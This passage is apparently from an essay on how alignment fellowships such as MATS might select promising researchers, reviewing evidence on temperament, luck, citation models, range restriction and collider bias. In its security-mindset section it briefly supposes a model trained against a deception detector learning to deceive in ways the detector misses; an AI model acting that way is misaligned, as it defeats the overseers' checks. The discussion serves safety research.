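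Leadership is also an unusual outcome measure. Senior officials and company executives need to be assertive, but people with good ideas don't always enjoy taking charge. When McCabe and colleagues translated their results into more familiar personality traits, the leaders appeared more agreeable than the non-leaders. Roberts and colleagues, however, found that creative scientists tend to be less agreeable than others. An alignment organisation may therefore need different people to run a team and to find a new approach to the problem.

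McCabe and colleagues showed the personality results to Robert Hogan, a psychologist who studies personality at work. He doubted that the leaders had succeeded mainly because of these traits, but thought a lack of them might have held some of the others back. On his reading, a selector should watch for serious weaknesses, such as giving up at the first criticism, but has little reason to prefer the most confident applicant over one who is confident enough.

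### What alignment mentors notice

Seven current and former MATS mentors described in interviews what distinguished their most promising fellows in the summer and autumn of 2022. Many fellows became discouraged when they couldn't find a good research direction quickly, or when their first one or two ideas failed. The best stayed curious and kept going even when they didn't yet know where the work was heading.

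The best fellows were also independent. Instead of waiting for their mentor when they got stuck, they read related work, wrote to researchers and found other fellows who could help. Mentors thought fellows generally underrated reading, and one mentor had gained a lot from reading everything on a leading alignment researcher's blog.

The mentors wanted more than temperament. Some wanted experience with language models, and several wanted clear communication and a concrete understanding of how AI could go wrong. But they rarely mentioned intelligence, although newcomers often worry about not being clever enough or not having a doctorate.

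There are several possible reasons for this. Mentors may find it awkward to say that their best fellows were cleverer, and quick thinking also makes it easier to read widely and explain ideas. MATS had already selected the fellows, so they may have differed more in persistence than in ability (range restriction). The interviews also share a weakness with Cox's study, because the mentors knew who had done well before they described anyone's character. If a fellow's first idea happened to work, her mentor had no chance to see how she would cope with failure.

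One person who had supervised machine-learning researchers for about eight years would nearly always hire someone in the top tenth on two or three of the qualities the mentors described, rather than an Olympiad star who was no better than the top third on any of them. The exception was some theoretical work, which may need genius.

### Looking for flaws in one's own plan

Yudkowsky and others argue that safety work needs the less common habit of continually looking for ways one's own plan could fail. They call this the security mindset, a term from computer security. The security expert Bruce Schneier illustrates it with a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer mailed in a card, and the manufacturer sent a tube of live ants to the address written on it. Most people would think only of ordering ants for themselves, but Schneier noticed that a buyer could have them sent to anyone.

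An alignment researcher with a security mindset might apply the same habit to a plan to train a model until a detector finds no more signs of deception. The researcher would ask whether the model had become honest, as an optimist would conclude, or had learned to deceive in ways the detector misses.

The habit should be especially useful in alignment, where feedback is so slow that other people may not catch a mistake for years, but nobody has shown that people who have it do better alignment research. It may also be more of a skill than a temperament, since security engineers practise it for a living. Someone who takes it too far may find a fatal flaw in every plan and never run an experiment.

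### Measuring temperament before someone starts work

The SMPY and Feist–Barron studies show that a questionnaire can provide useful information decades in advance. But SMPY paid its graduate students $15 each, and they had nothing to gain by flattering themselves. Someone applying to a fellowship has a strong reason to, and can easily guess that it is better to tick "confident" than "lazy". The same problem affects the evidence of motivation that MATS looks for in applications.

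Even honest answers change over time. When people complete the adjective list again six months later, their scores on a typical scale correlate with their first scores at 0.65 for men and 0.71 for women. That is stable enough to reveal average differences in a large group, but not to settle a close choice between two applicants.

Past work is harder to fake. Feist also studied members of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to a passage that Gwern quotes, he compared several signs of early promise with the members' lifetime productivity, and only the age at which they first did formal research had a statistically significant relationship with it. Selectors could similarly ask applicants what they have investigated without being told to, and what they did when it went wrong. The answers would still depend partly on opportunity, since a student who works every evening to pay the rent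 has little time for unpaid research.

Selectors should also consider how much these habits can change. Gwern quotes estimates that genetic differences account for 32% to 57% of the variation in personality traits linked to scientific productivity, so experience could still matter a lot. One alignment researcher reported becoming far more persistent and resourceful within about a year. If that is common, a fellowship could teach people what to do when they get stuck, and shouldn't permanently rule out an applicant who gave up on a first project.

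## The case that chance leaves little to predict

People who think luck outweighs ability, training, mentors and temperament can point to how hard it is to predict when great work will come. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize in Physics for the first paper he published. John Fenn won the chemistry prize for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

### Equal odds

The psychologist Dean Simonton has argued since the 1970s that creative success is largely a matter of probability. *Not Quite Equal Odds* describes his equal-odds rule, under which the number of successful ideas a person has rises in proportion to the total number they produce. If one paper in 20 is a hit, someone who writes 40 papers should have about two hits, and someone who writes 100 should have about five. Within a career, a scientist's busiest years should contain the most hits, but a paper from a busy year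 should be no more likely to be a hit than a paper from a quiet year.

In *Scientific Creativity*, Simonton explains why hits are rare. A creative idea has to do well on three criteria, and because the scores multiply, a very low score on any one ruins the idea. A scientist who wants more creative ideas must therefore accept proportionately more uncreative ones.

The equal-odds rule, in its usual version, allows scientists to differ in their hit ratio, the share of their work that succeeds, though people sometimes take it to mean that all scientists are equally good. *Strict Equal Odds* (2020) distinguishes this version from a strict one that gives everyone the same ratio. Under the strict version, a selector should look only at how much applicants produce, while under the usual one the quality of their past work is also worth knowing.

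Scientists who publish more papers tend to have a better best paper even if they learn nothing from practice, just as someone who rolls more dice is more likely to roll a six. *And, not or* reports that this sampling effect explains most of the link between how much scientists publish and their highest citation counts. But forcing out more papers won't necessarily produce more hits, because a scientist who splits one result into three papers has still made only one attempt.

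### A personal factor times a random draw

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. They identified each physicist's most-cited paper, counting the citations each paper received in its first ten years. That paper was equally likely to be the physicist's first, last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. Physicists tended to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but changes in how many papers they wrote each year fully explained this.

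The simplest explanation would be that all physicists draw their papers' impact from the same lottery, and that some buy more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues tested this and rejected it, because some physicists' papers consistently had far more impact than others'. They therefore gave each physicist a personal factor, Q, that stays the same throughout a career:

impact of a paper = Q × p

Here p is a random draw meant to represent the project's potential, and everyone draws from the same distribution. A project with a p of 15 would bring 30 citations to someone with a Q of 2 and 60 to someone with a Q of 4.

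On a logarithmic scale, the variance of p was 0.93 and the variance of Q was 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variance in papers' impact and Q for about 18%. This is probably the best single number supporting the chance view. But "luck" in the model covers everything that differs between two papers by the same person, including a shrewd choice of problem or a better collaborator, so some of the 82% may not be chance in the ordinary sense.

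### How often the weaker researcher wins

Suppose Mira has twice Jonas's Q. If Jonas is an average physicist, Mira is in about the top 7%. The table shows how often Jonas's best paper would still be better than Mira's, calculated from the published variances.

| Papers by Jonas | Papers by Mira | Chance that Jonas has the better best paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 20 | 20 | 16% |
| 60 | 20 | 35% |
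| 120 | 20 | 50% |

A committee that compared one paper by Mira with one by Jonas would prefer Jonas's almost a third of the time. With 20 papers each, both have probably been lucky at least once, so Mira's higher Q matters more. Jonas can compensate by writing more, but he needs about six times as many papers for an even chance. Sinatra and colleagues also illustrate how little writing more helps when Q is low. Doubling the number of papers adds only about seven citations to the best paper of a physicist with a Q of 1.2, compared with more than 50 for a physicist with a Q of 10.

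The same figures complicate the search for another von Neumann. The typical author of a one-in-a-thousand paper would be somewhere in the top tenth for Q and would also have been very lucky. This assumes the model still holds at the extremes, where the Olympiad results suggest ability may matter more.

### Why past work is still a useful predictor

A stable Q makes scientists' past work informative about their later work, even though the timing of their highest-impact paper is random. Sinatra and colleagues calculated Q separately from the first and second halves of 823 physicists' papers. For 95% of the physicists, the two values differed by no more than chance would produce.

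On this model, a selector can learn a lot from a long record and something from a short one, but can't tell when the best paper will come. With the published variances, the correlation between one paper's impact and the next's would be only 0.18. The average impact of a researcher's papers would correlate more strongly with Q itself, at 0.43 for one paper, 0.64 for three and 0.90 for twenty.

There are good reasons to doubt that prediction works this well in practice. Sinatra and colleagues used physicists' first 20 papers to forecast their h-index after 40. The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of the physicists, but it should have been for about 95% if the model's margins of error were right. The task was also easier than predicting the effect of later papers alone, because the h-index after 40 papers includes the first 20. *Predictability of Complex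 Systems* (2025), a review, reports that earlier h-index forecasts were much less accurate when researchers tried to predict the increase in a scientist's h-index instead of the total, and almost useless for early-career scientists.

The main sample also leaves out everyone who quit early. The random-impact rule held when Sinatra and colleagues included all physicists, but that doesn't show Q can predict which beginners will succeed. Their method requires ten years of citations for each paper, so nobody could use it on an applicant who published her first paper last year.

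### What Q measures

Sinatra and colleagues usually describe Q as an ability, but acknowledge that the mathematics would be identical if it reflected a scientist's education or institution. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) shows that something like Q can arise with no differences in talent. In its simulation, 1,000 scientists publish 25 papers each and receive their first citations at random. After that, authors mostly copy citations from one another, which favors scientists who are already well cited. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist ended up with three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If every paper's impact were an independent draw, the chance of that would be about 0.2%.

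The scientists in Simkin's simulation publish all their papers at the start, so his model doesn't test whether early papers predict later ones. Simkin also reports that Sinatra and colleagues calculated one of their comparison curves incorrectly. With the curve corrected, the Q model still fitted his simulated data better than a pure lottery did, but by much less.

Simkin adds that only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a leading prize in mathematics, are among the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, isn't one of them. But those six are among the most-cited 1% of mathematicians, far more than we would expect by chance. Citations seem to reflect some of a scientist's merit but miss a great deal of it. If Q is partly reputation, an employer who selects for it will get people whose work others cite, which is not quite what an alignment organisation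 wants.

Estimates of how much luck matters also vary. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the Q model to 28 fields in film, music, books and science, and found that luck accounted for only a little over half of the variance. In theoretical computer science, which some alignment research draws on, luck's share was 52%, one of the lowest in the sciences. That is still most of the variance, but it leaves a selector much more to predict than the 82% estimated for physicists.

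The timing isn't random everywhere either. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 12,000 American academics through their tenure decisions. Their most-cited paper tended to come before the decision, while its position was random in comparison groups outside the tenure system. *All downhill from the PhD?* (2020) found that the average citation impact of long-serving American researchers fell steadily over their careers, which is hard to reconcile with a constant Q. Incentives and career stage may therefore explain some of what looks like luck.

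### A test on software developers

Some alignment work is closer to software engineering than to physics. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) studied people who publish software packages and measured impact by how many other packages came to depend on their work. The timing of each person's biggest success was again close to random, with a slight lean towards the start of the career.

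Ibrahim and Zaki also separated two reasons why one success might predict another. If some developers are consistently better or better placed, a developer's projects should have similar impact even when they are many years apart. If success only brings a temporary boost, the similarity should fade as projects get further apart. In the main analysis, lasting differences between developers explained about a fifth of the link between one project's impact and the next's. This estimate rose to about a third, or to 100%, depending on which half of the data they used and how they handled a gap in the records. Lasting differences clearly exist, but their size is uncertain. They advise employers to look for consistency across many projects instead of one big or recent hit.

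They found no sign that generative AI had changed the balance between luck and the lasting factor, though they could rule out only large changes. They didn't know who used AI tools, and their data end in September 2025, before today's much more capable coding agents were released.

### Hot streaks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* that the timing of a scientist's best papers is not completely random. Among 20,040 scientists, the two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance, and artists and film directors showed a similar pattern.

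Liu and colleagues explain this with a hot streak, a period when a scientist's work is generally better than usual. They estimate that 90% of scientists have at least one, usually only one, and that it typically lasts four or five years. Scientists don't publish more during a streak. A streak can start anywhere in the sequence of papers, so the position of the best paper still looks random. The clustering is stronger evidence for hot streaks than the 90% estimate, which depends on fitting steps to a smoothed average that would rise and fall somewhat even in random data.

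Hot streaks make recent work harder to interpret. An applicant with three excellent papers in two years may be near the end of one, while an applicant with an ordinary record may not have had hers yet. A selector who judges only the last two years will overrate the first applicant and underrate the second.

Streaks may not be pure luck. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) found that scientists tended to work on varied topics before a streak and then concentrate on fewer. When exploring was followed by focus, a streak was 19% more likely to begin than the baseline. Exploring without later focus, or focus without earlier exploring, was associated with a lower chance than the baseline. This could mean that trying several topics helps people find a good one. It could also mean that people who happen to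 find a good topic stay with it, in which case the focus is a result of luck.

### Narrowly missing a grant

Chance also affects careers through selectors' decisions. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists whose applications for a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant had scored just above or just below the funding line. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. The two groups had been indistinguishable on every characteristic the researchers measured.

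Over the next ten years, the narrow losers who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as the narrow winners, and their papers had more impact. In the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

However, this comparison includes only those who stayed. A narrow miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. If the less determined or less able losers left, those who remained would look better even if failing had not improved their work. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of both groups remained. The losers still did better, so they conclude that the setback itself probably improved some people's work. They could not identify how, and their stricter statistical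 estimates only just reach the usual threshold for significance.

Failure doesn't seem to have benefited the group as a whole. About 12% fewer of the losers were still active, and those who were had a hit rate about 21% higher, so by a rough calculation the losers produced about as many hits in total as the winners. Some who left may also have done good research elsewhere. Wang and colleagues say that nobody should deliberately put obstacles in young scientists' way.

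Other evidence shows that winning has a lasting benefit, at least in money. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which applicants who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much later funding as those who narrowly lost. An employer who treats past grants as proof of quality may be rewarding luck in an early grant decision.

### What would follow for alignment

If this view is right, a fellowship should worry less about ranking its strongest applicants and more about how many serious attempts at research they get to make. A ten-week project is roughly one attempt, so a disappointing result is weak evidence against the person who did it. That would favour funding many people cheaply, each for long enough to try several ideas. Rejected applicants would also matter more, because MATS turns away most of its applicants, and those just below the cutoff are probably almost as promising as those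 just above it. If some of them leave the field because of one rejection, encouragement or a small grant to continue might be good value.

The view helps less with beginners than with established researchers. Q is a useful predictor for someone with 20 papers, but many applicants to an alignment fellowship have two or three, or none. The model uses only publications, so it can't show whether tests, references or interviews would reveal anything about these applicants' Q. Chance also doesn't explain everything that selectors fail to predict. The unexplained variation in MATS mentors' ratings, for instance, could also come from inconsistent mentors or from qualities that nobody measured.

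Equal odds also leaves out any harm from a failed attempt beyond wasted time and money. In alignment, a convincing mistake can misdirect other people's work for years, as Cammarata now believes his own early work on circuits did. A programme that funds many more attempts would also need people who can tell which ones have failed.

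## Why studies of gifted children and of eminent scientists seem to disagree

Decades of careful research support both people who stress ability and people who stress chance. Studies of gifted children, such as SMPY, find that a high early score greatly raises the odds of later achievement, while studies of eminent scientists repeatedly find people who did not stand out when they were young. Both findings are correct, and they seem to conflict mostly because the studies select people differently. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* (Kell and Wai, 2019) distinguishes studies that select people with high scores and then see what they achieved from studies that select high achievers and then examine their traits. The two designs can give opposite impressions of the same population.

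### Terman's missing Nobel laureates

The Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began the most famous study of gifted children in 1921. Teachers in California named their brightest pupils, and Terman's team tested them. He and his successors followed about 1,500 children, most with IQs of 140 or more, for the rest of their lives. Roughly two-thirds graduated from college, at a time when fewer than one in ten Americans did. The group included Lee Cronbach, who became a leading expert on psychological testing, and the physiologist Ancel Keys, but nobody in it won a Nobel Prize.

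Two boys whom the team had tested and rejected did win Nobel Prizes in physics. William Shockley shared the 1956 prize for his part in inventing the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won in 1968 for his work on subatomic particles. Critics have often told this story to show that IQ tests miss genius.

The story is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because Nobel Prizes are rare. Suppose one child in a million in that generation went on to win a Nobel Prize in science, and that having an IQ of 140 made a child 100 times as likely to win one. Terman's 1,500 children would then have produced 0.15 laureates on average, with an 86% chance of none. His study was far too small to show whether high scorers were more likely to win.

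It isn't very surprising that two laureates came from just below the cut-off, either. Children with IQs from 125 to 139 outnumber those at 140 or above by about ten to one, so they can produce more laureates even if each child is much less likely to become one. A child's score also varies from one test to the next. A boy who would average 142 over many tests, with scores that typically vary by five points, will score below 140 about a third of the time.

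### Why most eminent people were not early stars

The same reasoning applies to achievements less rare than a Nobel Prize. If 100 people in a population of a million become eminent scientists, and people who scored in the top 1% on a childhood test are 20 times as likely as everyone else to be among them, then about 17 of the 100 come from the top 1% and the other 83 from outside it. Most come from outside because that group has 990,000 people, while the top 1% has only 10,000.

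A psychologist who follows the gifted children will find that about 1 in 600 becomes eminent, compared with about 1 in 12,000 of the others, and may conclude that early ability matters enormously. A biographer who starts with the 100 eminent scientists may conclude that it hardly matters, because 83 of them were not gifted children by this standard. Both counts are correct, because the gifted children are only the top 1% and would have to be 99 times as likely as the others to become eminent before they supplied even half of the eminent scientists.

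Which figure matters depends on the decision. For a fellowship with 100 places and 10,000 applicants, the psychologist's figure is the relevant one, because it measures how much more likely a high scorer is to succeed. A field deciding whether to turn low scorers away for good should give more weight to the biographer's figure, because it would lose 83% of its best people by doing so.

### Why ability seems not to matter among experts

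Another common finding is that ability often seems unrelated to success among people who are already accomplished. Base rates don't explain this. Kell and Wai quote a 2016 book in which Anders Ericsson, the theorist of deliberate practice, and Robert Pool claim that IQ and productivity are uncorrelated among scientists. Kell and Wai attribute many findings of this kind to range restriction.

Their clearest example is professional basketball, where players' height barely correlates with their performance. Height still matters in basketball, but the correlation is weak because nearly all the players are very tall, and the short people who would have shown its value are not in the league.

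A formula gives the size of the effect when an organisation selects people by their score on the predictor:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole pool, r′ is the correlation within the selected group, and u is the spread of scores (the standard deviation) in the selected group divided by the spread in the whole pool. If scores follow a bell curve, u is 0.37 for the top 5%. If the correlation between the test and later research is 0.5 in the whole pool, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.19, and the denominator is about 0.89, so the correlation among the top 5% is 0.21. The test explains 25% of the variance in the whole pool and about 4% in the selected group, even though the test is the same and ability helps each person just as much.

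A correlation of 0.21 is also easy to miss. In a sample of 64 people, the number of eminent scientists Anne Roe examined, it would fall short of statistical significance about six times in ten. So if a fellowship admits people for their coding scores and then finds that those scores don't predict who does the best research, it has learned little about whether to keep the test.

The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that results vary as much among people who share a high score as among people who share a low one. If ability matters more at the very top, as the Olympiad contestants' record of Fields Medals suggests, the correlation among the selected would fall by less than the formula predicts.

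Kell and Wai are most concerned about studies that leave out the top of the range. A study of professional boxers that includes no champions can't show what champions have that other professionals lack. To show that differences remain among experts, they compare US senators with members of the House of Representatives. Senators were twice as likely to have attended a university whose students average around the top 1% for ability. But a rich and well-connected family may help someone get into both Harvard and the Senate, so this is weak evidence about ability.

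Range restriction can shrink a positive correlation almost to zero, but in this formula it can never make one negative. It therefore can't by itself explain the studies Kell and Wai mention in which taller professional basketball players were, if anything, slightly worse. The same problem arises with the much larger claim that the world's best scientists had slower starts than scientists just below them.

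### A review of 34,839 top performers

That claim comes from *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth, Hambrick and Macnamara, 2025), a review in *Science*. David Hambrick and Brooke Macnamara had earlier challenged Ericsson's claims about deliberate practice. The review covers 19 datasets with 34,839 adults who reached the top internationally, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, famous composers and the world's best chess players.

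The most widely repeated result is that early stars and adult stars are nearly 90% different people. In sport, 82% of the juniors who competed internationally never did so as adults, and 72% of the adults who competed internationally had not done so as juniors. So for every 100 international juniors, 18 go on to compete internationally as adults, and those 18 make up 28% of about 64 international adults. That makes about 146 different people, of whom only 18, or 12%, competed internationally at both ages. In chess, the review finds that the world's top ten players under 14 and the top ten adults are also nearly 90% different people.

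This way of measuring overlap makes turnover look dramatic, especially when the two groups differ in size. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large, so at least 80% of the top earners would be different people even if every gifted child became a top earner. Income is also a poor measure of achievement, since a brilliant mathematician may earn less than an average surgeon. Beautiful Minds' *Rethinking the Origins of Greatness* is generally sympathetic to the review but calls its use of test scores and earnings dubious.

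Part of the turnover is regression to the mean. An exceptional result usually reflects some temporary advantage as well as lasting ability, and the temporary advantage tends to disappear. A 14-year-old who went through puberty early may outswim their peers until the others catch up. Childhood maths scores probably depend less on this kind of advantage, so the turnover in sport may be a poor guide to how long an intellectual lead lasts.

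Despite the turnover, early success was a very strong predictor of adult success. In seven samples with a combined 1.8 million people, the odds of reaching international championships as an adult were 49 times as high for athletes who had reached them as juniors as for everyone else in their sport. But fewer than 1% of young athletes had reached them as juniors. If the true share was 0.8%, this advantage would mean that about 28% of the successful adults had been successful juniors, almost exactly what the review reports. The turnover in sport is therefore a real example of the base-rate effect.

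### Slower starts among the very best

Güllich and colleagues also compared the very best adults with those just below them, and these results are harder to reconcile with the studies of gifted children. The 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had lower citation rankings early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won. In Germany, 45 laureates had been less likely to receive a scholarship as students than 307 winners of the country's highest science award, and had taken longer to become full professors.

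Athletes and chess players show a similar pattern. Athletes who became world-class had performed worse in their early years than those who only reached national class. Chess players who reached the world's top three were 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those who reached only fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points weaker at 14. The chess comparison involves only 24 players, and some of the gap at 14 may come from when they were born, because older players grew up with fewer tournaments and without strong chess computers.

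These differences are moderate. Among scientists, the review found that laureates made slower early progress than the other prizewinners, by 0.41 standard deviations. A randomly chosen laureate would have had a slower start than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 61% of the time.

Güllich and colleagues considered whether the pattern could be a statistical illusion. They correctly point out that range restriction and regression to the mean would weaken the link between early and late performance but not make it negative. However, collider bias can make it negative, and their argument doesn't rule that out.

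### How selection reverses a correlation

A collider is something that two other things both affect. If researchers study only people who share it, those two things can look related even if they are unrelated in the whole population. *The ABL Rule and the Perils of Post-Selection* (2026), a paper about reasoning in quantum mechanics, gives a medical example. In a population of 10,000, 1,000 people have condition A and 1,000 have condition B. The two are unrelated, so 100 people have both. Either condition causes the same symptom, and a doctor sees only the 1,900 people who have that symptom. Of these patients, 10% of those with A also have B, but all of those without A have B, since otherwise they would not have the symptom. The doctor might conclude that A protects people from B.

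Geneticists face the same problem. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) warns that selecting participants this way can inflate, weaken or reverse the apparent effects of genes on disease.

To see how a positive correlation can turn negative, imagine 1,000 young scientists, 100 of them early stars. Later, 30% of the stars and 10% of the others make a major discovery, so early success predicts discovery. Now suppose a historian studies only the scientists who became well known, either by being early stars or by making a major discovery.

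| | Made a major discovery | Did not | Share who made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All early stars | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| All other scientists | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Well-known early stars | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Other well-known scientists | 90 | 0 | 100% |

Among well-known scientists, early stars are much less likely to have made a discovery, so the historian might conclude that early success makes discovery less likely. The same pattern can appear under a less strict rule for becoming well known. Suppose that all 30 stars with a discovery become well known, along with 14 of the 70 stars without one, 72 of the 90 others with a discovery, and 8 of the 810 others without one. Then 68% of the well-known stars would have made a discovery, compared with 90% of the other well-known scientists.

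The epidemiologist Michel Nivard made this objection in a preprint within two weeks of the review's publication. He argues that early and adult performance can be positively related in the population even though they are negatively related among the elite, and that the negative slope is "the mechanical consequence of selection", in a passage quoted by *Selektions bias* on the Danish blog Punditokraterne. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised the same possibility and remarked that short basketball players seem to do well in the NBA. A short man has to be exceptionally fast or accurate to get into the league, so the short players in it can be as good as the tall ones.

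### Does collider bias explain the slow starts?

In Nivard's simulations, a person's chance of being in the elite sample depends on both early and adult performance. The objection depends on whether this is true of the real samples, because Güllich and colleagues mostly chose people for their adult achievements. If early and adult performance have a positive linear relationship, choosing people only for adult performance can't reverse it. The very best adults would still tend to have been better when young than the adults just below them.

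Nivard's assumption is plausible for Nobel candidates. A physicist can attract nominations through one great discovery or through a long and distinguished career, and an impressive early record helps build such a career. Nominees who never made a prizewinning discovery would then need a stronger early record than the laureates to enter the sample. The assumption fits chess much less well, since players enter the world's top ten on their current rating alone.

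A reversal can also appear when selection depends only on adult performance, if there is more than one way to reach the highest level. Suppose early training adds between 0 and 5 points to an athlete's performance. One athlete in a thousand also has a rare talent worth 10 points, and talent is unrelated to how much anyone trains. Athletes with more than 10 points are world-class, and those with between 4 and 5 are national-class. The national-class athletes have all trained nearly as much as possible, because they lack the rare talent and their points come only from training. The world-class athletes all have the talent, and training has added only 2.5 points to their performance on average. They therefore trained less on average than the national-class athletes, even though training improves every athlete's performance.

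*Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes a similar argument about expertise research in general: few people reach the top, and they get there through different combinations of strengths, so a predictor that helps people early on may appear weak or harmful among world-class adults. This pattern appears in the paper's simulations and in records that follow chess players and athletes over time. The size and even the direction of the result depend strongly on who stays in the sample and how narrowly the researchers define the elite.

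We might see the same pattern among Nobel laureates whether a slow start helps, makes no difference or does harm, so the pattern is very weak evidence that it helps. This doesn't prove that selection caused the laureates' slow starts. To find out whether a slow start helps, researchers would have to follow a large group of young scientists from the beginning, including those who never become well known, and compare the chances of success for fast and slow starters.

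Güllich and colleagues don't seem to have answered the collider objection publicly. In June 2026, Güllich and Barth repeated in *Annual Athlete Turnover of 36% in Olympic Talent Promotion Programs* that successful juniors and successful adults are largely different people. The objection doesn't affect that claim, which rests only on counts of who was successful at each age. *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a Rutgers guide for parents, rightly accepts that most young stars don't become adult stars, but warns that a negative correlation within an elite group doesn't support slogans such as "early success hurts you".

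### Should selectors avoid early stars?

Güllich and colleagues go further than the evidence allows when they advise elite training programmes against selecting people for top early performance. They correctly argue that most future champions are outside the group of early stars, but a programme with few places has to consider how likely each candidate is to succeed. In their own data, the early stars had 49 times everyone else's odds of success.

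That figure exaggerates the difference between the candidates a real programme chooses from. "Everyone else" includes people who play only as a hobby, whereas an academy usually has to choose between the best junior and one who is nearly as good. The best junior's advantage over the second-best could be small, and the review doesn't rule out that the second-best has better prospects. Güllich and colleagues think the most promising young people are above average but not the very best, and have practised seriously in several disciplines. They base this profile largely on comparisons within elite groups, so it needs testing on people whose results nobody yet knows.

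The turnover is a better argument for letting people in later. Güllich and Barth pooled 37 samples of youth sports academies and national junior squads, with 44,287 athletes from 42 countries. On average, 36% of the athletes changed each year (the mean of the shares joining and leaving). These programmes were meant to find talent early and develop it over many years, but in practice they try out many young athletes and soon replace most of them. Many future champions therefore get in after the first round of selection.

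Even a good forecast will often be wrong when success is rare, so the high turnover doesn't show that the programmes choose badly. The turnover might do some harm, though, because children who are dropped may give up the sport. Research fellowships could face the same trade-off if they admitted people for short periods and kept only those who did well.

### Breadth or early specialisation

The review also found that Nobel laureates had studied or worked in more scientific fields than winners of lesser prizes, and had more experience outside science, for instance in the arts or another profession. The laureates averaged about two such outside pursuits. The difference between the two groups was 0.58 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen laureate would have a broader background than a randomly chosen winner of a lesser prize about 66% of the time. Similarly, world-class athletes had practised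 two other sports for an average of nine years when they were young.

Güllich and colleagues suggest three ways breadth could help. People who try several fields may be more likely to find the one that suits them best. They may also become better at learning, because each field presents different kinds of problems. And they may avoid the risks of narrow early training, such as injury, burnout, or getting stuck in a subject they no longer enjoy.

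All of this is plausible, but collider bias could create the pattern too. If people can become eminent through either intense specialisation or an unusual combination of skills, the two will look like alternatives in a study of eminent people, even if the best preparation is plenty of both. The historical record may also be uneven. The Nobel Foundation publishes an autobiography of nearly every recent laureate, and biographers write more about laureates than about other good scientists, so we are more likely to know that a laureate painted or played the violin.

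Güllich and colleagues cite other evidence that doesn't depend on comparing laureates with runners-up. Among 911 operas by 59 famous composers, an opera tended to be more successful if the composer had already written many works across all genres, and less successful if he had written many operas of the same type. That analysis still covers only composers who became famous. They also cite Liu and colleagues' work on hot streaks, although in that study exploring several topics made a streak more likely only when a period of focus followed.

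Research on young athletes supports a more modest conclusion. *Early sport specialization and youth athlete health*, a review, describes earlier work that found athletes don't need to specialise early to reach the elite level. It adds that the studies are few and often poor, and that they don't show that playing several sports is better for everyone.

This is at least a reason not to treat the time an alignment researcher spent in another subject as wasted. A physicist who moves into alignment at 28 will have less relevant experience than someone who has studied machine learning since 18, so she would get a lower score under a formula like the one MATS used for its tenth cohort. That penalty may be reasonable for a ten-week project, but it is harder to justify when forecasting the next 20 years of her work.

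## What the MATS selection records show

MATS has records that can partly test whether a formula like that one picks the right people. An analysis dated 10 May 2026, made up of 31 short studies, compares applications to its sixth to tenth cohorts with later outcomes, including the scores that mentors gave fellows during the programme. MATS wanted the results in time to redesign selection for its eleventh cohort. This is the most direct evidence on what predicts good work by new alignment researchers, although many of the comparisons involve fewer than 100 people.

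The analysis is on a website that names no author and is separate from MATS's own site. MATS almost certainly produced it, because it uses applications, references and mentor evaluations that only MATS would have. It also mentions that someone called Sanyu regraded some old applications, and MATS's profile of Sanyu Rajakumar describes him as the manager who runs its application process. The text refers to "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, which suggests that an AI model did much of the work. In several places the written conclusions contradict the tables next to them, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

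### How MATS chose its tenth cohort

MATS used a language model to screen the roughly 2,200 applications for summer 2026, reject those that clearly fell short, and grade the rest against a set of rubrics. For the empirical track, the largest, MATS combined these grades into a composite score, with research skills counting for half. Mentors read the applications of the roughly 600 people with the highest composite scores, often gave them interviews or work tests, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list.

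The analysis counts 791 finalists in the empirical track, partly because MATS advanced some people by other routes. For instance, it added 133 people whom the language model had recommended for a particular "stream" (a mentor or team of mentors with a shared research agenda).

### What predicted admission

Mentors ranked 147 of the 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, or 9%. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 across all these applicants, but only 0.68 among the finalists.

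The higher figure is misleading because MATS used the composite to decide which applicants the mentors would see. The 892 applicants who never became finalists could not be ranked, and they make up 58% of the unranked applicants. Based on the published figures, the composite placed a ranked applicant above one of those 892 about 93% of the time, but above an unranked finalist only 68% of the time. The lower figure, 0.68, is a fairer measure of how well the composite matched the mentors' choices, but it still only compares two judgements that people and software made before any research had begun.

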